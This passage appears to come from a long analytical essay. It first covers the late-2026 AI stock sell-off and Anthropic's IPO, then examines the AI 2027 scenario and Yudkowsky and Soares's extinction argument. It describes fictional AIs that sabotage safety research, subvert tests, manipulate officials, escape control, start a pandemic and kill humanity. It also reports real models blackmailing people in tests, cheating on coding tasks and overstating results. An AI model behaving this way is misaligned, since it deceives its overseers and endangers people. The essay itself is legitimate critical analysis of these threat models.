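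The fifth link, losses for lenders and damage to the wider economy, had not happened. Lenders were nervous. In October CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 16% and Oracle's close to 9%, yields typical of risky borrowers. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave will default within five years, or about 18% a year. But Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Minevich wrote on 18 November that the situation fell short of a debt crisis, and the Bank of England, as noted earlier, found little effect on other markets.

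It is too early to judge the effect on the wider economy, because people who lose money on shares cut their spending gradually. *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* (Baker, 2026) describes how the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, estimates the effect of a $10 trillion fall in share prices. If people spend three cents less a year for each dollar they lose, consumption drops by $300 billion, or about 1% of American output. Furman adds only 0.3 percentage points to that drop for lost investment, because most of the equipment is imported. Baker expects a much deeper downturn, because he thinks enthusiasm for AI has inflated the whole stock market.

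On Furman's assumption, the $2.5 trillion fall in Nvidia's market value would reduce spending by $75 billion a year, or about 0.25% of output, if the shares never recovered. That is too little to cause a recession by itself.

### Predictions made during the sell-off

On 13 November, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that things were "starting to fall apart". Three days later, he wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble". His main reasons were that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing the industry and that AI developers' products were too easy to copy to earn them much profit. He also thought that Anthropic would find it hard to sell shares during a crash, though he declined to predict whether it would find enough buyers.

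Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Trading began at $111.50 and the shares closed about 17% above the offer price, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*, a digest of news coverage. Anyone who bought at the opening price was down about 13% by the close. Within a week the shares were below $83, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune, but by 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price.

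So Marcus was wrong about the share sale but right, at least for a while, about its effect on other companies. On the day of the listing, he argued in *It doesn't look Anthropic's IPO is going to save the tech industry* (Marcus, 2026) that the sale would not rescue them, and the main American indexes all fell by about 2%. Two days later, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the sell-off was continuing.

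"Game over" is harder to score because Marcus didn't say how far prices had to fall, or for how long. One possible standard is from Greenwood, Shleifer and You's study of past booms, which counts a fall of at least 40% in an industry's shares as a crash. Nvidia's fall from its peak was close to that, but Nvidia is only one company, and Broadcom, another big AI chipmaker, was up 6% for November when Nvidia was down 29%.

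Baker was more cautious. On 23 November he said that the bubble was deflating fast but that prices might partly recover. He had thought that the hyperscalers might come out of a crash unharmed, because cancelling their building plans would save them money, but he now admitted that Alphabet's fall counted against this.

### Is one executive essential to the boom?

In the subtitle of his post of 16 November, Baker argues that anyone who believes the boom can't do without Huang already believes it is a bubble. Judging by the rest of the post, his reasoning is that companies that make money from AI chips will keep buying them whoever runs Nvidia, and will buy from a rival if Nvidia's chips get worse. If the boom can't survive without Huang, it must depend on something that only he provided. Baker thinks this was generous financing for customers, which would make much of the demand artificial.

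The argument applies only to people who think Huang is essential to the boom. Someone could believe that Nvidia needed his skill in planning new chips and still expect the boom to continue without him. Investors seemed to take this view on 12 November, when they sold Nvidia's shares and bought its rivals'. Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager quoted by Xinhua, said that people would switch to another company's chips if Nvidia's were no longer the best.

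To show that there is a bubble, Baker also needs evidence that Nvidia's financing created most of the demand. He says that the bulk of its chips appear to have gone to companies it subsidised, but this is hard to confirm from the known sums. The guarantees are worth at most about three months' sales at the current rate, and The Information's figure of $170 billion is worth about four and a half months' sales. But a customer that receives a dollar of investment can often borrow several more, so Nvidia's support may have paid for more chips than these sums alone could buy.

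### A trigger from outside the chain

INET, the European Central Bank and the governor of the Bank of England had suggested many possible triggers, but not the resignation of a chief executive. Kindleberger's account of past crises would lead one to expect this. The resignation mattered for a reason the bubble story had identified in advance. Huang had arranged the deals that kept weaker customers buying, so his departure put their funding in doubt, even though their funding wasn't why he left.

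But investors had other reasons to sell. Oil prices were rising and traders saw a 91% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, both triggers on INET's list. California's attorney general had also subpoenaed Nvidia over whether advanced chips had reached China and whether the company had misled investors. *The NVIDIA Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites an allegation by Culper Research, a firm that bets against companies it criticises, that at least 20% of Nvidia's sales had gone through China. Nvidia puts the share far lower. If investors sold because they were worried about losing those sales, or about fines, their selling is weak evidence about whether AI is a bubble.

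The pattern of losses gives some support to the bubble story. Companies that depend heavily on borrowing, such as Oracle and the neoclouds, did worse in 2026 than richer ones, and Marcus had named two of them in June. But shares in indebted companies usually fall further in any sell-off, and much of the damage to Oracle and CoreWeave came before Huang left.

A forecaster needs to say what should happen after the trigger, even if they can't name the trigger itself. Otherwise they can treat any fall in prices as the start of the collapse. For vendor financing, the useful figures are Nvidia's support for its customers and its sales over the next few quarters. If Nvidia cuts that support and its sales fall, the sales depended on the financing. If it cuts the support and sales keep growing, the financing mattered less than critics thought. If it leaves the support in place, the November fall will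 be little evidence either way.

### Can a collapsing sector hold a record share sale?

Investors gave an AI company $81 billion in the middle of the sell-off, which is evidence against "game over". That is almost four-fifths of Minevich's total for global AI funding in the third quarter. The bubble story requires funders to withdraw, but many of them were competing to invest.

A record share sale shows that investors still have money and want to buy, but it is less reassuring because the same was true early in the dot-com crash. In April 2000, AT&T Wireless raised $10.6 billion in what was then the largest initial public offering in American history. The Nasdaq had already fallen by more than a quarter from its peak, and most of its decline was still to come.

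Still, the sale lets Anthropic pay for a great deal of computing without help from its suppliers, which delays the moment when it might have to cancel orders. CoreWeave has no comparable reserve of money, and lenders were already treating it as likely to default. By early December, investors were refusing cheap financing to the weakest companies while still offering huge sums to one of the strongest. That could bankrupt several neoclouds, but the rest of the chain would follow only if the leading developers ran short of money too.

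## The AI 2027 scenario and its dated steps to extinction

As long as the leading developers can raise money, they can keep building the more capable systems that the extinction story depends on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, gives the most detailed version of that story, with a date for almost every step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it. He and his colleagues started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and discarded many drafts before they had one they found plausible.

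The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its coding agents are useful but unreliable. By early 2026 they make OpenBrain's work on algorithms 50% faster. Early in 2027 China steals one of its models, which tightens the race between the two countries, and by March OpenBrain has automated coding. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and by September a model called Agent-4 is better at research than any human.

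Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but the developers could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Its goals end up being to succeed and to advance AI research, and it treats the company's rules as obstacles. OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

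The story splits here, and in the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests, and officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. By the end of 2027, people have lost their last realistic chance of control. American and Chinese AI systems direct a huge build-up of robots and factories, then arrange a peace deal that both governments welcome but that secretly serves the machines. In 2030, the AI that results from this deal kills nearly all humans because they are in its way.

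In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a very small group controls the AI. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, discussed both endings in AXRP's episode *50*, an interview that the AI safety podcast released in August 2026. He said the authors had tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the politics believable. (The group's later scenario, AI 2040, describes what it thinks governments should do.)

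### What each link rests on

The AI Futures Project published supplements to the scenario that forecast when AI will automate coding and how fast superintelligence will follow. Others cover the goals AI might acquire, computing power and security. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the whole exercise to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which prepare people for a war whose course nobody can predict. The political links in the scenario rest on judgement. Lifland says that for government involvement and misalignment, the team wrote down what they thought most likely.

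| Link | Date in the scenario | Basis | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 2025 | extrapolated trends | in wide use |
| Automated coding | March 2027 | quantitative model | measured, not yet complete |
| Automated AI research | August 2027 | quantitative model with many estimated inputs | partly measured |
| Misaligned goals | September 2027 | list of hypotheses, then judgement | bad behaviour observable, goals not |
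| Superintelligence | December 2027 | quantitative model, but mostly judgement | none |
| US–China race | from mid-2026 | forecasts of chips and security; judgement, in the manner of a war game, on politics | chips and model quality measurable; no merged Chinese project |
| Handover of power | late 2027 to 2029 | judgement | none |
| Deaths of nearly all humans | 2030 | judgement | none |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then they could mostly extend straight lines on graphs. After that, in the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so progress no longer follows those lines. They thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or five times slower.

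### The date for automated coding

*AI 2027* dates automated coding by extending a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Time horizons have doubled every few months. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* extends this growth until it reaches a superhuman coder, an AI that can do anything the company's best programmer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast gives equal weight to steady doubling and to a steeper curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

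In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal attacked the steeper curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that the authors had little evidence for the 10% figure and gave no uncertainty range for it, even though it strongly affects the date.

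In their reply, the authors admitted important limitations and a few errors. They fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, which moved the median date on Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. But they maintained that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland also defends the curve's general shape. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

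That is a fair argument that the curve will bend, but not that it will bend by a particular date. Lifland told AXRP that he had chosen the original 10% crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland called this unavoidable until forecasters find a trend they can agree on. The link is specified, since anyone can watch time horizons grow, but its date depended heavily on the authors' choices.

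### The research-speed multiplier

To get from automated coding to superintelligence, the authors use a multiplier that compares the speed of research with and without help from AI:

Calendar time = time human researchers would need / multiplier

At 10 times normal speed, a year of progress takes 1.2 months. The multiplier already includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it is much lower than the speedup in coding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because people still have to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. This is the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, which Morris applied to drug discovery.

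The multiplier also covers only algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to them and the other half to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by about 5.5 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI or extra computing power:

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier at the start |
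|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 |

At a constant multiplier of 5, the first step would take almost ten months. In the simulation it takes about four, because the multiplier rises during the step. On the median dates, 118 years of human research take thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028, and the scenario is a few months faster.

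These medians are very uncertain. For the last step, AI 2027's 80% range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research. Its range for the arrival of superintelligence starts in June 2027 and ends after 2100. AI 2027 later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The arithmetic is clear and anyone can change the inputs, but nobody has observed the quantities that matter most.

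### The later model's three stages

In December 2025 the authors replaced their original models with a single one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. AI automates coding, until it could replace a company's entire programming staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers at all.
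3. AI improves itself, possibly at an accelerating rate, until it reaches superintelligence and eventually the limits of intelligence.

Research taste matters so much because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, however easy coding becomes, and better taste gets more out of each one. Lifland says the third stage depends on which of two quantities is larger, M or β. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient. The AI's taste improves, which multiplies the value of its research by 10^M. But the easiest discoveries are gone, so the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much accumulated research. If M is larger than β, each gain arrives sooner than the last, but if M is smaller, progress slows unless the company adds computing power.

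If the first doubling of research speed takes a month, ten doublings would take just over three months in the original model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. On Lifland's median settings for the new model, if better taste is the only source of speedup, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and ten would take 26 months. More computing power would shorten that. Doublings get faster through taste alone in 38% of the simulations, so an explosion remains possible but is no longer the central case.

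Full automation of coding also came three to five years later in the new model than in the old one. The biggest reason was an error in the old model, in which an AI that doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the rate of progress, even though discoveries get harder to make. The authors say such corrections changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did.

### How the predictions have done so far

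Some of the scenario's dates have passed, and the AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. OpenAI, for example, was worth $500 billion in October 2025, about six months after the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company reaches that valuation in about two months, so reality moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

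The overall score was about 65%. It combined scores for whole categories so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, would not dominate. A plain average of the predictions would have given 75%.

Revenue was slightly ahead of AI 2027's forecast, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace. METR's time horizons were on pace (1.04) compared with a central run of AI 2027's original model, but well behind (0.66) compared with the originally published graph, which contained an error. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, were far behind. AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind, mainly because AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping when the scenario was written.

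By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70–90%, with about 75% as their working figure. At that rate AI would automate coding in mid-2027. Progress may well have sped up, but the authors had also dropped some old predictions from the score, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly. Their biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used to track it. China also had not merged its AI companies into a national project, which it begins to do in mid-2026 in the scenario.

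The scenario's record for 2026 is just as mixed. It has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annual revenue that year, which is close to OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion in late November. But it also has the stock market rising 30%, with Nvidia among the leaders, and by 20 November Nvidia's shares had lost about a third of their value since January.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have moved their timelines both later and earlier. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was already 2028, a year later than in the story. At the end of 2025, his median for the full automation of coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected. Part of Kokotajlo's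 change was a judgement call, as a new Anthropic model impressed him enough to lower the time horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one.

In August they moved their dates slightly earlier again and now relied most on a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. A METR study found gains as low as 4%, though METR believes its method understated them. Starting from 4% would add almost two years.

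### Measurements of automated research in late 2026

Since the autumn of 2026, outsiders have had much better evidence about the middle steps of the scenario. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models completed tasks of about an hour half the time. Public models now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

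Real research is harder for them, probably in part because much of it has no answer that a computer can check. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Agents there therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, not a day or more. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after OpenBrain gets one in the scenario.

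METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came closest to measuring the multiplier. It used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the scenario's multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026, which covers only algorithms. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they have to advance three times as fast to double the total, a multiplier OpenBrain reaches in January 2027.

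So Anthropic may be keeping pace with the scenario or slightly ahead of it. It could also be behind, because AI didn't cause all of the speed-up and progress may be slower on tasks that are harder to specify. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The weakest results concern new ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method. However, in preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts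 at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's test is small because it covers only one invention, but it bears directly on the skill that separates the later model's first stage from its second.

### Where the AI's goals come from

There is no comparable measurement for goals. Lifland calls alignment one of the hardest parts of the scenario to predict. The team listed goals that training might produce, argued about them at a whiteboard and picked a set that seemed reasonable. Lifland recalls giving those particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Before they started, the team's median view was that the AI would be misaligned in some way. He would like a model of how training selects among possible goals, but he doubts that one would be useful until researchers understand the process better.

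Real models show some of the behaviour that the scenario describes. In the scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-3 makes unimpressive experimental results look exciting before its honesty training is complete, and Epoch AI found that the models it tested also overstated their results. But a model may do this simply because its training rewarded reports that looked good. The scenario depends on a model that pursues hidden aims across many tasks and passes them on to its successor.

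Filan objected to that last step because OpenBrain's researchers fail to give Agent-4 the goals they want, yet Agent-4 succeeds with Agent-5 at the first attempt. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much high-quality thinking into the problem, and holds back its other work to gain time. It may also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil new ones. These explanations are possible, but researchers can't test them on an AI as capable as Agent-4 until someone builds one.

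### Superintelligence and institutions

Alberto Romero agrees with most of the scenario up to the end of 2026, but not with the speed of what follows. In his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), he argues that AI 2027 "hand-waved the gap" between having a superintelligence and transforming the world with it. An AI that can do everything better than people isn't necessarily doing it. Politicians may shut the project down or fail to grasp what it is. Workers who fear for their jobs may protest, and investors may lose patience if huge spending doesn't raise output. Offices keep their old procedures, regulators want paperwork, and nobody can build robots as quickly as they can update software.

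Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, answers part of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He separates obstacles to AI progress, such as limited computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If smarter AI researchers can get more out of the same chips, superintelligence can arrive before the economy has changed much, and it can then plan around the frictions Romero describes.

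In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets past institutions by making itself so useful that officials who ignore its advice lose out to those who follow it. The US and Chinese governments fear each other's weapons, so both set up special zones where they waive the rules for robot factories. Some delays remain outside the zones, such as "excruciatingly slow" drug approvals.

Competition has pushed governments into rash decisions before, but this mechanism requires officials in two rival countries to make the same choice within about a year. It also does little to rebut Romero's point about manufacturing. AI 2027 has the zones producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a figure that depends on its estimate of how fast robot factories could multiply.

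Lifland gives a related reason why Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain rather than escaping like the rogue AIs in many other accounts. Leading companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI would have little computing power, and its escape would alert everyone if it were noticed. An AI that stays can win over first the company and then the government. The argument is strongest if one company is far ahead. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its American rivals, but when its authors graded their predictions, they put the real lead at zero to two months. With several close competitors, Lifland expects a more dangerous race but also more centres of power that can check one another.

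### Why the takeover takes until 2030

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the AI doesn't kill anyone until mid-2030. Filan asked why something so capable would wait. Lifland said that it loses very little by waiting, because it is already confident that humans won't take back control. He said it is waiting for an industrial base that can run without them, and robots and factories take time to build even when software improves in weeks. He conceded that it may be strange for the AI to be so sure of its control over people and so unsure of its own supplies, and that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

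The delay also makes the danger harder to observe. AI 2027 puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, when the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier and the AI appears obedient. From then on, each peaceful week looks the same whether the AI is safe or waiting to act. A safety test might still distinguish the two cases, but in the scenario Agent-5 has subverted the tests.

Even if every earlier step in the scenario happens, Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would then kill all humans below 50%. He says that many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. Once machines run the economy, keeping people alive would take very few of the machines' resources. They could move everyone to one part of the planet and build on the rest. An AI might keep people alive because it cares about them very slightly, or as its side of an implicit bargain with distant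 aliens who care about humans. Amadori and colleagues would still count permanent subjugation of that kind as the same catastrophe as extinction.

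## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the route left open

Kokotajlo and his colleagues dated almost every step of AI 2027, so critics could attack the steps one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give no dates and don't commit to particular steps. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, and much of the dispute over their book is about whether anyone can be so sure of the outcome without knowing the route.

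### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. If anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", they write, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and policy publication Lawfare, sets out their reasoning at length. It comes down to four premises:

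1. Companies grow AI instead of designing it. Engineers arrange billions of numbers and let a fairly simple algorithm adjust them until the system performs well. Nobody can read those numbers and see what the system will do.
2. An AI grown this way acquires goals that nobody chose. Training it to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue things, but not exactly the things its developers intended. Evolution similarly favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream.
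3. A superintelligence could achieve those goals better without us. It would have other uses for the land, energy and materials that people need, and little use for people.
4. If there were a conflict, the superintelligence would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test AI and fix its faults, as they did with cars and planes, only while it is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, the first serious failure would leave no one to fix it, so methods developed on weak systems must work on a strong one at the first attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose faults may appear only when it is too far away to repair.

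Few people dispute that companies grow AI, but the book's other premises are more controversial. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to live happily could probably kill us, but says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't properly defend their other assumptions. Lifland doubts that a misaligned AI would kill everyone even after taking over, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

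If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. That would be terrifying, but Yudkowsky is far more confident. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure requires an average probability of nearly 99.9% per premise, even assuming that someone will build superintelligence.

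The convergence argument doesn't remove this problem, because every route requires an AI whose goals conflict with human survival. Any doubt that an AI would have such goals lowers the probability of every route at once.

### What the takeover story is for

Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI called Sable. It gets around its developers' safeguards, steals a copy of itself, and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

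Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, that their story "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made may be plausible by itself, but together the choices make the whole path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they wanted to show how their abstract arguments could fit together, and that some people take a danger more seriously once they can picture it. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, not because they are sure events will start soon. They expect the real future to be stranger, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

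The supplement also sketches three other ways the story could begin:

- A breakthrough in memory or learning produces AI that is far more general than before.
- Language models stop improving and people say the bubble has popped, but years later researchers find a better algorithm.
- There is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy while people patch its faults, until one ordinary Tuesday AI systems become able to push humanity aside if they work together.

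So a crash in AI shares wouldn't refute the book, even if it exposed real limits in today's models.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and say they lacked the time and space. But they claim that almost all routes lead to ruin, and one story with three alternative openings can't establish that. The openings differ in how AI becomes powerful, but all assume a powerful AI would have the wrong goals.

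Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite anyone who finds the Sable story unconvincing to write an equally detailed story of how things go well. In their experience, such stories make AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is useful, but it can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is partly about how easy AI is to align.

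### Losing to Magnus Carlsen

People usually explain the convergence argument with chess. If you play Magnus Carlsen, you can't predict his moves, but you can be sure that you will lose. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the chess program Stockfish 17. They would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. As AI gets smarter, they expect its actions in the real world to become harder to predict, even as it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

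Chess ratings show how sure one can be. For a player rated D points below the opponent, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Carlsen's rating is above 2,800. Against an opponent rated 2,800, a beginner rated 1,000 can expect to score about one point in 32,000 games.

Radioactive decay is similar. An atom with a half-life of one minute has even odds of decaying in the next minute. Nobody can say exactly when it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is about one in a billion billion. People have good evidence that different routes lead to the same outcome in chess and in radioactive decay, because they have observed a great many games and atoms. Nobody has observed a conflict with a superintelligence, so the argument depends on how closely such a conflict would resemble chess, with its fixed rules, known gap in skill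 and defined win.

#### Fixed rules

The laws of physics are fixed too, but people don't know everything those laws allow. Yudkowsky and Soares think this favours the AI. Even in chess, knowing the rules doesn't tell you all their consequences, and a stronger player knows more of them. In the physical world, a superintelligence could make moves that nobody knew were possible.

But the AI would first have to learn those moves. A chess program can practise against itself millions of times inside a computer, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. An accurate simulation of the real world requires a lot of real-world data, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out, and somebody has to collect it.

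Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data than people do, design its technology with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they add that it could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people and the need for physical tests probably wouldn't hinder it much.

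Fast thinking isn't enough, for the same reason Morris gave about drug discovery. If a new technology needs five years of experiments, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait five years for the results. The book's answer therefore depends on the AI needing far fewer experiments or running them much faster. That may be possible for some technologies but not others, and nobody has measured it for the ones in the Sable story.

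#### A known gap in skill

Nobody can measure how much smarter than people a superintelligence would be, because none exists yet. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer the question by definition, since they mean an AI smarter than all of humanity put together. Kraus doubts that an AI only moderately better than people could easily invent something like self-replicating factories.

Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people would have nearly all the armies, factories and power stations at the start of a conflict with an AI. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat AlphaZero, a program rated about 3,500, if AlphaZero starts without its queen. This estimate comes from a calculation, not a match. Newer programs, however, have beaten grandmasters in fast games even when starting without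 a knight. So extra pieces can make up for less skill, but the stronger the opponent, the more extra pieces are needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army wins because it already has modern weapons and the factories that made them. An AI would first have to acquire these in a world that people control, and the comparison leaves out how it would do so.

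On the other hand, an AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to beat them. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* discusses the chess engine Stockfish's trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. People can recognise some fortresses that Stockfish misjudges, but it still beats them at chess.

Chance plays a bigger part in real conflicts than in chess. In the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, one reader argues that real life is so far beyond human understanding that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replies that under great uncertainty such an advantage shows only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle for power. This objection holds if people shut the AI down after its first failure, but not if it can wait and try again.

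#### A defined win

A chess program tries to win because its developers built it to, and in chess one side can win only if the other loses. An AI's aims might not conflict with ours. If they did, it might get what it wanted by trading with people, outcompeting them or killing them. The chess analogy therefore supports only the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict, and the reason to expect a conflict has to come from the claims about its goals.

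### Can evidence count against it?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say that Yudkowsky and Soares have almost no evidence for those claims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should make predictions about today's systems as well as future ones, and that a theory that doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three have an interest in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their critics say this work will destroy the world.

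Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone's good behaviour could be dismissed this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would believe that without a specific reason.

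The book's supplement does list evidence from real systems. Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human faults. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, gives a less human example, the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. A reader of the Mechanize essay makes a better objection, that an AI doesn't need alien goals to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

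Probability theory limits what either side can do with such evidence. If H is the theory and E is bad behaviour by today's AI:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H, given E) + P(not E) × P(H, given not E)

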